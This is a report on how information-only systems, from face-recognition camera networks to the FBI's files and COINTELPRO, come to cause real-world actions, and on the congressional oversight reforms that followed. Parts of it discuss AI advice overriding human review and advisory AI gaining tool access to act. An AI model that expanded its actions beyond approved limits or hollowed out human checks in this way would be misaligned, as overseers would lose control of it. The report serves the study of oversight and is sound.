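# How monitoring-only AI systems drift into taking actions in the world

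## What separates watching, advising and acting

Many government and company systems produce only information. A camera network records a street, and an intelligence bureau keeps files on people. Some of these systems later cause arrests, debts or blocked connections. Legislatures vote for some of these changes, but others happen without anyone clearly deciding on them.

Project NOLA, a New Orleans nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, gathers video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. According to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde added live face recognition in 2022, and about 200 of the cameras now compare passers-by with "hot lists" of roughly 250 people. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025) described an app that individual police officers could sign up for to get each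 match as an alert on their phones. After ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, state police sent Project NOLA the escapees' details. The cameras picked out two of them in less than ten minutes, and officers arrested one.

The cameras only compared faces and sent a message, and officers made the arrest. Whether such a system "acts" depends on how the word is defined. In this report, a monitoring-only system is a system or agency that is permitted only to output information and has no power to change anything outside itself. An advisory system recommends an action that a person must decide on and carry out. An acting system makes the change itself, for instance by blocking a connection or issuing a bill. The human check is the point at which a person must approve, alter or reject an output before anything happens. Drift is a change, in one step or many, by which a monitoring-only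 or advisory system comes to cause actions in the world, whether or not anyone planned it. These definitions apply to an office of clerks as much as to software, and some of the fullest records of drift come from agencies that worked on paper.

### Four stages between a sensor and an effect

The standard breakdown of the problem comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage separately and to any degree, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and entirely manual at the next.

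| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording camera | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Camera with face matching | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Risk score | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic block | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The risk score is the hardest row to classify. A score of 0.83 on a tax return is analysis. Once a manager adds the instruction "open an investigation above 0.8", the software in effect selects the decision, even though neither the score nor the model behind it has changed. With an automatic block, such as a filter that drops network traffic matching a known attack, people still choose what to block, but they do so when they write the rule, and nobody looks at the individual case.

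*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The older four-part version is more useful for studying drift because it separates analysis from selection, and that boundary is easy to cross without changing the software. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do, as well as taking over some of their tasks. A clerk who used to investigate cases and now approves a computer's findings has a different job, even if the job title is the same.

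### Five routes from information to action

A system can cross from watching or advising into acting in at least five ways.

1. It can gain a new legal power. In July 2022 the New Orleans council voted 5 to 2 to let police use face recognition in certain investigations, reversing a ban from 2020, as The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported.
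2. Engineers can add a new technical connection. Often this means write access: permission to change records, send messages or issue commands in another system, where before the system could only read. Project NOLA's phone app is a modest case, and tool calls, which are outputs of a language model that surrounding software executes as commands, are one reason some people expect advisory AI to turn into agents.
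3. Managers can remove the human check. A bank whose employees used to read a credit score before refusing a loan might let the software refuse everyone below a cut-off.
4. Habitual acceptance of advice can leave the human check in the rules and empty it in practice. A caseworker who approves every recommendation for a year is an example.
5. A body that only watches can hand its information to one that can act. Project NOLA sends face matches to the Louisiana State Police and to federal agencies, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

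Real cases usually combine several of these, and people who rely on the last one can dispute that anything has changed. The New Orleans police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the live alerts to city officers in April 2025 over doubts about their legality. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), a piece for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes emails from that November that show officers still sending photos to Project NOLA to find suspects. When a privacy researcher complained, the department answered that the requests were not a "use" of face recognition and dismissed the complaint. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" that uses private surveillance to get around duties that bind the police. For spotting drift, the fact that a match can lead to an arrest matters far more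 than who owns the cameras.

Drift is easy to confuse with function creep, an older and better-known idea. Dekkers, writing on Dutch migration control, uses the term for data collected for one purpose and then used for another that was unintended or unauthorised. Pereira and Raetzsch (2022), in *From banal surveillance to function creep*, studied number-plate readers in Denmark, where the same technology serves parking, environmental zones and policing. Function creep in this sense is a change of purpose, which can happen without any change in the system's effect on the world, and drift is a change in that effect, which can happen while the purpose stays the same. Police who store the plates that a parking firm collected have a new purpose for the data but have not yet done anything to anyone. A network monitor drifts when it starts blocking the attacks it used to report, even though its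 purpose and data have not changed.

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term more broadly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...", which also covers the network monitor. The narrower sense is more useful here, because rules that limit what data may be used for will not necessarily apply to a system that keeps its purpose and gains the power to act.

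### When advice amounts to a decision

If a caseworker accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations, the software has determined 99 of the outcomes, even if the caseworker officially makes the decisions. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show a problem, since good advice should usually be accepted. How often people accept mistaken advice is more informative, but few organisations can measure this in their daily work because they would need to know the right answers independently.

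People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. A fraud investigator can make the first by ignoring a fraudulent claim that the software passed, and the second by pursuing an honest claim that it flagged.

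Experiments can measure commission errors because the researchers plant the mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, and most tools in use wouldn't have a 30 percent error rate straight after a perfect run, so the size of the drop won't carry over directly to hospitals. But these limits don't easily explain why even very experienced readers lost so much accuracy.

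However, people do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that people in both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. The study tested only commission errors, so it did not measure how often people miss problems because no alert appeared. A 2018 study by Stevenson, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

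Working conditions seem to account for some of the difference. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, notes that officials may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, and that people without the time or skill to judge a case may approve the advice without properly checking it.

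Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that whoever drafts the options holds part of the power to decide, even when someone else signs. The main example is Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to rule directly, and then faced more documents than one person could read. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, which only the emperor could approve or replace. Approving a draft was quick, but rejecting it meant going back to the underlying papers and composing a new answer, so the draft generally became the decision. Niu sees the same imbalance when an official works from AI drafts, and adds that an official who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can blame the software.

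The argument's weak point is that the emperor may approve draft after draft because his secretaries are good at guessing what he wants, in which case he has lost little. Niu's statistical test of ten industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024 has a similar problem. As a country's public services became more digital, its AI failures became less likely to appear in a public incident database. This could be because smooth administration hides its mistakes or, as Niu concedes, because it makes fewer. The main estimate is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the version that is significant uses data from six countries. The claim about how hard it is to reject a draft has stronger evidence, since the labelling experiment supports it directly.

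Suppose an office has ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and one of them must approve or reject every alert before anything happens. Together they have 10 × 8 × 3,600 = 288,000 seconds a day. With 4,800 alerts a day, each alert gets 60 seconds. If alerts rise tenfold, to 48,000, each gets 6 seconds, and the office would need 100 reviewers to get back to 60. The rule requiring human approval has not changed, so someone who inspected the office only by reading its rules would not see that the reviews had become shorter.

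Now suppose that approving an alert takes 5 seconds and rejecting one takes 60, because the reviewer has to open the file and write a reason. If reviewers reject a share *p* of the alerts, the average alert takes 5 + 55*p* seconds. Reviewers who have 60 seconds per alert can reject every one. If they have only 6 seconds per alert, *p* can be at most 1/55, or about 1.8 percent, which is some 870 alerts a day. If 5 percent of the alerts are wrong, there are 2,400 errors a day, and more than 1,500 of them get through even if the reviewers recognise every error at a glance. This would happen even without automation bias, because the reviewers don't have time to reject more alerts.

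*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists known remedies, including having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring a reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of approvals. Requiring a reason either way would remove the imbalance between the 5 seconds it takes to agree and the 60 it takes to disagree. It would also make every alert slow to review, so at 48,000 alerts a day the office would have to hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for an alert, or give up on individual review. Giving up can look reasonable by then, because a manager who sees that reviewers approve 98 percent of alerts may conclude that they add nothing and treat their habitual approval as a reason to remove the human check.

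### What a legislature can use to see inside an agency

Legislatures have several tools for finding out about such changes. An authorising law sets out what an agency may do, so a new power should need a new vote. Budgets show what an agency buys, if the money passes through the legislature in enough detail. *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026) reported that New York's police paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require. Lawmakers can require regular reports, as the New Orleans council did for police drones in August 2026 (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). Auditors can examine contracts and logs that an agency would not volunteer, and hearings make officials answer questions on the record. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews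 it, so the agency has to justify the power again. Political scientists call this kind of active inspection "police patrol" oversight, and contrast it with "fire alarm" oversight, in which lawmakers wait for citizens, courts or journalists to raise a complaint. Fire alarm oversight costs less but depends on someone outside the agency noticing a problem.

In August 2022, two weeks after lifting the city's ban on face recognition, the New Orleans council passed rules for its use. The council dropped a draft requirement that a judge approve each request after judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. It kept a requirement for quarterly reports on how often police sent requests to the state's fusion center, an office where law enforcement agencies pool data, and whether arrests followed. Project NOLA's alerts went directly to officers' phones and never appeared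 in those reports, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. Lagarde says he was open about the system from the start, but it became widely known only through a *Washington Post* investigation in May 2025, about three years after live matching began. Stanley notes that by then it had played a part in dozens of arrests. Two council members had written an ordinance that year to expand police use of face recognition, but one of them withdrew it in August 2025, saying through a spokesperson that it needed further study.

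## The FBI, 1936 to 1976: from keeping files to disrupting groups

From the 1930s to the 1970s, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) kept files on people and groups that it considered subversive. Between 1956 and 1971 it also ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a set of secret operations to break up some of those groups. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the Church Committee, a Senate select committee led by Frank Church of Idaho that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. For its report *COINTELPRO* (1976), the committee's staff read more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents and questioned many of the agents who had run the operations.

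The FBI's domestic intelligence work was much closer to monitoring alone than the Bureau as a whole, whose agents investigated crimes and made arrests. Presidents asked the Bureau for information about political movements, and no statute allowed it to sabotage those movements.

### An order to gather information

Congress had little part in setting up this work. According to the Church Committee's *The Development of FBI Domestic Intelligence Investigations* (1976), Attorney General Charles Bonaparte created the Bureau by order in 1908, after Congress stopped the Justice Department from borrowing Secret Service agents. Some congressmen wanted limits on the Bureau, but they imposed none after Bonaparte assured them that an attorney general would always know, or should know, what its agents were doing. In 1924, after wartime round-ups and mass arrests of radicals, Attorney General Harlan Fiske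 Stone tried to limit federal agents to investigating illegal conduct.

President Franklin Roosevelt loosened that limit. In 1934 he ordered the Bureau to investigate the Nazi movement in the United States, which it treated as a one-time assignment. In August 1936 he asked for more systematic intelligence on "subversive activities", particularly fascism and communism. The Church Committee based its account of both instructions on memoranda by J. Edgar Hoover, the Bureau's director. In 1939, as war broke out in Europe, Roosevelt gave the FBI the lead in investigating espionage and sabotage, and publicly asked local police to send it what they found.

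The government had good reason to want this information, because Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were all running intelligence operations against the United States. But subversion, unlike the crime of espionage, had no definition. Attorney General Robert Jackson warned in 1940 that there were no definite standards for subversion, as there are for murder or larceny, and that people in office tend to see anyone who wants to replace them as subversive. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) quotes his warning at length.

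Without a definition, the Bureau had no obvious point at which to close a file. It investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for more than 25 years to find out whether it had Communist connections, even though an agent had reported in the first year that the group tended to "steer clear of Communist activities". When a field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either. Hoover had said that the government could end or greatly reduce the wartime intelligence structure after the emergency, but according to the Church Committee's *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era*, it did neither. By the 1970s headquarters had over 500,000 domestic intelligence files, including 65,000 opened in 1972.

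The Bureau also kept lists of people to detain in an emergency. The lists dated back to 1939 and had names including Custodial Detention, the Security Index and the Administrative Index. When Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act in 1950, the Justice Department defied it by approving the Bureau's own criteria. The Church Committee found that at least 26,000 people were on such a list at one point. A detention list is still only information, but someone has already chosen the people to arrest, so little remains to be decided when an emergency order comes. It resembles the risk score after a manager has added the instruction "open an investigation above 0.8".

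### The first disruption programme

Some agents were harassing Communists before the Bureau had a formal programme for it. William Sullivan, who later ran the Bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division, testified that field offices had long used tactics to "divide, confuse, weaken" organisations, but only sporadically.

By 1956, trials under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government, had exposed more than 100 of the Bureau's informants. Officials held a series of conferences about recruiting replacements, which led to a proposal for a programme, coordinated by headquarters, to disrupt the Communist Party. Hoover approved it in August 1956. In the first operations, the Bureau used informants to inflame the party's arguments over Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin, and got the tax authorities to pursue members who had gone underground.

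Bureau witnesses told the Church Committee that the FBI started the programme because the Supreme Court had made the Smith Act unenforceable. But the court decided those cases in 1957, after the programme had begun, so they couldn't have prompted it. The committee suggested that the witnesses may have been thinking of a 1956 ruling about tainted government witnesses. Frustration with the courts may well have kept the programme going.

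The methods came from work against foreign spies. An agency that finds a Soviet agent may feed him false information or make his superiors distrust him, and the Bureau thought it had done this well during the war. It also had evidence that the Communist Party had helped Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, so using the same methods against the party seemed a small step. "We did not differentiate", Sullivan said. The committee preferred to call the result covert action, which in US law means secret government activity intended to influence conditions abroad.

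| Programme | Years | What prompted it | Who it reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Lost informants, court rulings, Soviet espionage | Party members, then from 1960 people in groups from the NAACP to a scout troop |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | The existing programme against the Communist Party | Candidates for office, sponsors of antiwar marches |
| White Hate | 1964–71 | Klan violence that local police would not deal with | 17 Klan groups, nine other groups, few additions |
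| Black Nationalist | 1967–71 | The riots of summer 1967 | The Black Panthers, most Black student groups, King's nonviolent organisation |
| New Left | 1968–71 | Campus protests, especially at Columbia University | Almost every antiwar group |

The Socialist Workers Party had no part in espionage, and the Bureau conceded that the party had never engaged in organised violence. The party's hostility to the Communist Party had even made it useful to the first programme. When asked why the Bureau had targeted it anyway, the head of the COINTELPRO unit said he did not think the Bureau "discriminates against subversive organizations". By 1968 the targets were even vaguer, and the supervisor of the New Left programme could define the New Left only as "more or less an attitude".

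The White Hate programme was an exception to this loosening. It mostly kept to its original list of targets, which Bureau officials credited to their unusually good informants inside the Klan. More surveillance may have kept the list narrow in this case.

### How collection led to action

The Church Committee divided intelligence activity into collecting information, disseminating it, and taking covert action to disrupt or discredit people. It found that collection creates a demand for more data, and that an agency with information about a target faces strong pressure to use it.

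One reason is that an agent trying to split a group needs to know about its members' rivalries, money troubles and marriages, and informants were already reporting on people's private lives. In a briefing paper for Hoover's testimony on the 1967 budget, officials wrote that the Bureau reviewed everything it learned about the target groups "for its potential for use under this program". The earlier programmes grew out of years of investigation. But in 1967 the Bureau set up its Black Nationalist programme at about the same time as the section that investigated black nationalist groups, so long-standing files made disruption easier but were not strictly necessary.

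Sharing reports could lead to action even when nobody planned to disrupt anything. James Ahern, a former New Haven police chief, described FBI reports made up mostly of rumours that had crossed his desk, many of which his officers had discounted. The rumours gained credibility on their way to Washington and led the government to position federal troops near the city.

COINTELPRO operations often consisted only of passing on information. The Bureau gave the tax authorities the names of hundreds of underground Communists, which led to 262 investigations, according to a 1958 briefing paper for the Cabinet. In San Diego, it tipped off the police about supposed "sex orgies" at the Black Panthers' headquarters. The police looked for grounds to enter, found two outstanding traffic warrants for a member, and raided the building. The Bureau's field office later reported that, as a "direct result"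 of the raid, other members had severely beaten the woman who let the officers in.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, played a similar supporting role. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* says that a programme called MINARET monitored the messages of people on a watch list, including Church himself and his fellow committee member Howard Baker. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976) reports that the NSA also passed on what it intercepted. The FBI was one of the agencies that used the watch list, and it was running COINTELPRO at the time. The NSA therefore had a channel to an agency that was disrupting groups, though this does not show that any particular disruption began with an intercept.

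### One operation from start to finish

Field offices proposed 3,247 COINTELPRO operations and headquarters approved 2,370 of them, or about 73 percent. The Communist Party programme accounted for 1,388 of the approvals and the Socialist Workers Party programme for 45. Slightly more than a quarter of the approved operations aimed to set groups or their members against each other, and about as many spread propaganda. Some operations were petty, such as mailing a Reader's Digest article to college administrators, but others could have led to someone's death. In one, the Bureau sent an anonymous letter telling the leader of a violent Chicago gang that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for you".

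A smaller operation in St. Louis shows how the process worked. The target was a woman who was probably white, given the Bureau's interest in her friendships with Black men. The Church Committee called her husband "Mr. B" to protect the couple's privacy. She was a target of two programmes at once because she was an officer of ACTION, a biracial civil rights group, and helped lead the city's branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which opposed the Vietnam War.

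1. Two informants reported that Mr. B had been asking suspicious questions about his wife's relations with Black men in ACTION. They did not know whether his suspicions were true.
2. The field office proposed an anonymous letter to confirm them. It hoped that the resulting "marital tempest" would cost both organisations one of their leaders.
3. Headquarters approved the proposal, and the office sent Mr. B a letter in black ink.
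4. In June 1970, four months later, the field office reported that the couple had separated after a series of arguments. It conceded that the letter was probably not the only cause but wrote that it had "certainly contributed very strongly".

The last claim deserves some doubt. Headquarters had told field offices to give themselves the benefit of the doubt about whether an operation had caused a result, and agents who reported good results often received a commendation or a bonus. Even so, they reported results for only 527 operations, or 22 percent of those approved. Nobody can now say how much the letter affected a marriage that was already in trouble. The sequence of decisions is much clearer. The informants had reported no crime and no plan for violence, and the only useful information in their reports was that a husband was jealous.

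Every COINTELPRO proposal needed human approval at headquarters. An assistant director or someone more senior usually made the decision, and reviewers turned down more than a quarter of proposals. But they judged proposals by the Bureau's interests. The New Left supervisor testified that before recommending a letter to a spouse, he would ask what the Bureau stood to gain if the couple split up, and whether it was "worth it". Reviewers also worried that the Bureau would be embarrassed if anyone traced an operation back to it. The official in charge of inspections said that he checked whether offices were pursuing the programme effectively, and that its propriety was not part of his job. George Moore, who headed the section on racial matters, said "No, we never gave it a thought" when asked whether anyone had discussed the legal authority for the programme.

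### Who knew outside the Bureau

The Bureau kept COINTELPRO secret even from much of its own staff, but Hoover hinted at it to his superiors. In May 1958 he wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and a White House adviser about a programme "to promote disruption within the ranks" of the Communist Party. In a briefing paper for the Cabinet six months later, he described using informants to stir up arguments and sending anonymous mailings to party members. Robert Kennedy received a vaguer account in 1961, shortly before he became attorney general. The Church Committee found no record that any of these officials objected or asked to know more.

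Later attorneys general received hints that were easy to miss. In September 1965 Hoover wrote to Nicholas Katzenbach that the Bureau was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan, citing its exposure of an insurance kickback scheme. Katzenbach replied the next day, praising the Bureau's informants without mentioning disruption. The Bureau treated his reply as approval. Katzenbach testified that he remembered neither letter and asked whether it would have made sense for the FBI to seek approval from attorneys general who would have refused. In 1967 his successor, Ramsey Clark, received a ten-page memorandum with a sentence about "provoking scandal" inside the Klan. Clark thought he had probably never read it.

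Some members of Congress may have known about the programme against the Communist Party from early on. For the budget hearings on seven fiscal years between 1958 and 1967, Bureau staff wrote papers for Hoover to use in secret, off-the-record testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee. The paper for 1963 described "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare" against the party. No transcripts exist, so nobody can establish what Hoover told the members. If he followed the papers, a few congressmen knew about the programme when they voted to fund it, but he told them nothing about operations that could seriously harm people, such as letters to spouses. The Bureau could not show that it had told anyone outside about the Socialist Workers Party, Black Nationalist or New Left programmes.

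The targets had suspicions but little proof. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the committee, said at a hearing that members of his family had told him for years that the FBI did such things, and that he had assured them they were wrong. Fire alarm oversight depends on complaints that lawmakers believe, and the victim of an anonymous letter has little evidence to show them.

### How Congress found out

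Military surveillance came to light first. Between the mid-1960s and 1971, the US Army created files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, including Senator Adlai Stevenson and Congressman Abner Mikva, who had attended peaceful political meetings. Its agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they suspected a local dissident might be there. In early 1971, Sam Ervin's Senate subcommittee on constitutional rights held hearings on the Army's surveillance.

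On 8 March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. The burglars, who called themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI, were one of several groups that Voice and Biles (2021) credit with examining the agencies' documents in these years. Newspapers published some of the papers, a few of which carried the unfamiliar heading "COINTELPRO". On 27 April the Bureau ended the four programmes still running, citing "security reasons". Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, sued for more documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Justice Department released some in late 1973.

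In the department's own inquiry in 1974, its lawyers worked from summaries that the Bureau had written. These left out the targets' identities, and the lawyers could compare only a sample with the originals. They called some operations "abhorrent in a free society" but advised against a criminal investigation, partly because they judged the interference with free speech to be "insubstantial". The Church Committee objected that they had reached this view by splitting the operations into small categories, so that letters to spouses made up about 1 percent of the total, regardless of how much each letter had hurt the people concerned.

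In December 1974 the *New York Times* published Seymour Hersh's article on the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) spying on antiwar activists. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* counts 126 full committee meetings, 40 subcommittee hearings, some 800 witnesses and 110,000 documents. Church and his Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, got President Gerald Ford to pledge cooperation. Documents sometimes came late, but staff used internal reports to work out what else to request, and could read files that no outsider had seen before.

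Even with this access, the committee could not be sure it had found every operation. The Bureau first told the committee that it had found no COINTELPRO-type operations after April 1971, then found two, and the committee discovered a third. The order that ended the programmes had left room for further operations in "exceptional circumstances", and agents were to file these operations under individual cases. A complete check would have meant searching over 500,000 case files.

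The committee concluded that many illegal or abusive domestic operations ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. The timing at Media fits this conclusion well, since the Bureau had not announced that it had changed its view of the methods. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1976), found that neither the Justice Department nor Congress had adequately controlled FBI domestic intelligence, though it also found that questionable techniques were infrequent.

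### The Bureau's defence and the committee's critics

Bureau officials argued that they were facing real violence and doing what the country wanted. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, rioters burned parts of several cities in 1967, and some radicals planted bombs. Clarence Kelley, who became director in 1973, said that FBI employees had done what they felt presidents, attorneys general, Congress and the public expected of them, and that doing less "would have been an abdication".

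The Church Committee accepted much of this. It found that presidents and attorneys general had demanded results without setting limits, and had sometimes asked for political intelligence for their own use. It also listed cases in which domestic intelligence probably saved lives. Informants reported a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, and a check of the Bureau's files helped to uncover a plot to kill a visiting head of state. The authorities responded in these cases with further investigation, protective measures, searches or arrests, so the cases support keeping some domestic intelligence but do little to justify sending anonymous letters.

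The evidence that disruption worked is mostly the opinion of the people who did it. Moore and the unit chief both thought the Klan programme very effective, though the unit chief conceded that the Bureau might eventually have managed without it. Moore was less sure about the Black Nationalist programme ("Maybe we just gave it a nudge"), and no Bureau witness thought the New Left programme had generally been effective. Ordinary intelligence collection also had a weak record. GAO estimated that of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 percent led to a conviction and about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that these figures left out investigations of groups. GAO answered that its sample of group files was large enough to show that group investigations rarely gave warning of violence either.

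Critics of the committee said that it was serving Church's campaign for president, which he announced in March 1976, and that congressional inquiries were damaging the security and credibility of the intelligence agencies. The murder of Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975 drew public attention away from the abuses. The concern about security is stronger for the committee's work on foreign operations than for its work on COINTELPRO, because the Bureau had closed that program four years earlier and the committee had agreed not to identify the Bureau's informants. Tower accepted that there had been excesses but wrote separately that Congress should not restrain the president's discretion over national security more than necessary. The inquiry led to a permanent Senate intelligence committee, new guidelines for the FBI and a law requiring warrants for some wiretaps.

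Of the five routes, the FBI mainly took the last, handing information to people who could act on it. These people were often in the Bureau itself, and the rest were police officers, tax officials, employers or reporters. The Bureau gained no new legal power to disrupt anyone and kept its human check to the end. Hoover decided to start COINTELPRO in 1956 on the advice of his own officials. A House subcommittee may have heard about part of the program within a year or two, but Congress as a whole learned of it through a burglary and a reporter's lawsuit. The program's name became public after 15 years, and a committee of Congress examined the Bureau's files after about 19.

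## American oversight reforms since 1974 and their results

In September 1974, newspapers reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly worked against the elected government of Chile. That December, before the Church Committee had held any hearings, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which required the president to approve and report the agency's operations abroad. The FBI guidelines followed in 1976 and the wiretap law in 1978.

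These reforms apply at different stages. The covert action rule governs the step from collecting information to acting on it, while the guidelines control when the FBI may open an investigation. The wiretap law controls collection, and for many years it barely regulated what agents did with the results.

### Covert action as a reportable event

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than those meant solely to gather intelligence, until the president had found each one important to national security. The president also had to report each operation to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion". Before the amendment, aides could keep a president's approval vague so that he could deny knowing about an operation that went wrong. Under the amendment, the CIA could still collect intelligence without a presidential decision on each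 operation, but it needed one before trying to influence events abroad.

By the late 1970s the CIA had to brief eight committees. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number to two, the House and Senate intelligence committees, extended the reporting duty to every intelligence agency, and called for notice before a significant operation began. In extraordinary circumstances the president could limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders. If he gave no advance notice, he still had to report in a timely fashion and explain the delay.

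A report could satisfy the rule without giving the committees much information. In 1984 the CIA mined harbours in Nicaragua. Its director, William Casey, had mentioned the mining to the Senate committee in one sentence of a long briefing. The committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, wrote him a furious letter when he realised what the agency had done.

Iran-Contra was a much harder test. In August and September 1985 Israel shipped American-made missiles to Iran with the approval of President Ronald Reagan, who hoped to free American hostages in Lebanon. In November the CIA helped fly out another shipment without a presidential finding. The agency's deputy director insisted on one, so on 5 December Reagan signed a finding meant to approve the CIA's actions retroactively. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later destroyed it. In January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, in which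 he told the CIA not to inform Congress.

Oliver North, an officer on the National Security Council staff, diverted some of the profits to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Congress had barred agencies involved in intelligence from supporting the Contras. North's defenders argued that the council's staff was not such an agency and so, unlike the CIA, could support them.

Congress learned of the arms sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine had reported them. That was about 15 months after the first shipment and ten months after the finding that Reagan kept from the committees. Justice Department lawyers concluded that December that the words "timely fashion" gave the president almost complete freedom over when to report. Although the requirement for a finding couldn't force him to tell Congress promptly under that wording, it did make CIA officials ask for a signature,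 and it left investigators with evidence of who had approved what.

Congress closed part of this gap in 1991, after President George H. W. Bush had vetoed an earlier version. A finding must now be in writing or, in an emergency, be written down within 48 hours. It cannot approve something an agency has already done or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. The president can still delay notifying Congress, although the Bush administration said it expected to report within a few days.

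The 1991 law also defined covert action for the first time. It means government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends its role not to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition leaves out:

- activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and traditional counterintelligence;
- traditional diplomatic and military activities, and routine support for them;
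- traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it.

The exclusion for traditional military activities has caused the most trouble. When Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, the government ran the raid as a covert action under the CIA's director. If a military commander had directed the same raid, it might have fallen under the exclusion. In 2009, the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon was labelling secret activities as preparation for future operations, and that much of this work looked like intelligence activity the committee should oversee.

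Congress widened the exclusion in 2018 by declaring that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are traditional military activities. Separate laws require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, so Congress still learns of them, but only afterwards, and from a different department through different committees. The exclusion for intelligence gathering is also hard to apply in cyberspace, because the access that lets an agency copy files from a foreign network will often let it damage the network too. The legal category depends on what the agency intends to do, which outsiders can't determine from the software.

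Another limit, which matters more for domestic agencies, is that the rule covers only influence abroad. A separate clause forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. But a domestic programme like COINTELPRO falls outside the definition of covert action, so the FBI would not need a presidential finding to start one.

### The gap at home

Attorney General Edward Levi tried to fill this gap with guidelines that took effect in April 1976. To open a full domestic security investigation, the FBI needed specific facts giving reason to believe that a person or group was or might be involved in force or violence that broke federal law. An early draft would have let the Bureau take "preventive action" against some imminent violence, but Levi dropped this after criticism, so the final text gave agents no general permission to disrupt anyone.

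The FBI had about 21,000 domestic security investigations open in mid-1973, fewer than 5,000 when Levi issued the guidelines, and about 600 six months later. Most of the decline came before the guidelines, while Congress and the press were examining the Bureau. The later drop was proportionally steeper, which suggests the guidelines also contributed.

A future attorney general could rewrite the guidelines without asking Congress, so the Church Committee wanted a statute. In 1979 the Carter administration and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a charter for the FBI, with the support of its director, William Webster. Civil liberties groups thought it was too permissive and some conservatives thought it was too restrictive, and it failed without a vote in either chamber. A much larger bill covering the other intelligence agencies also failed, but part of it became the short Intelligence Oversight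 Act of 1980.

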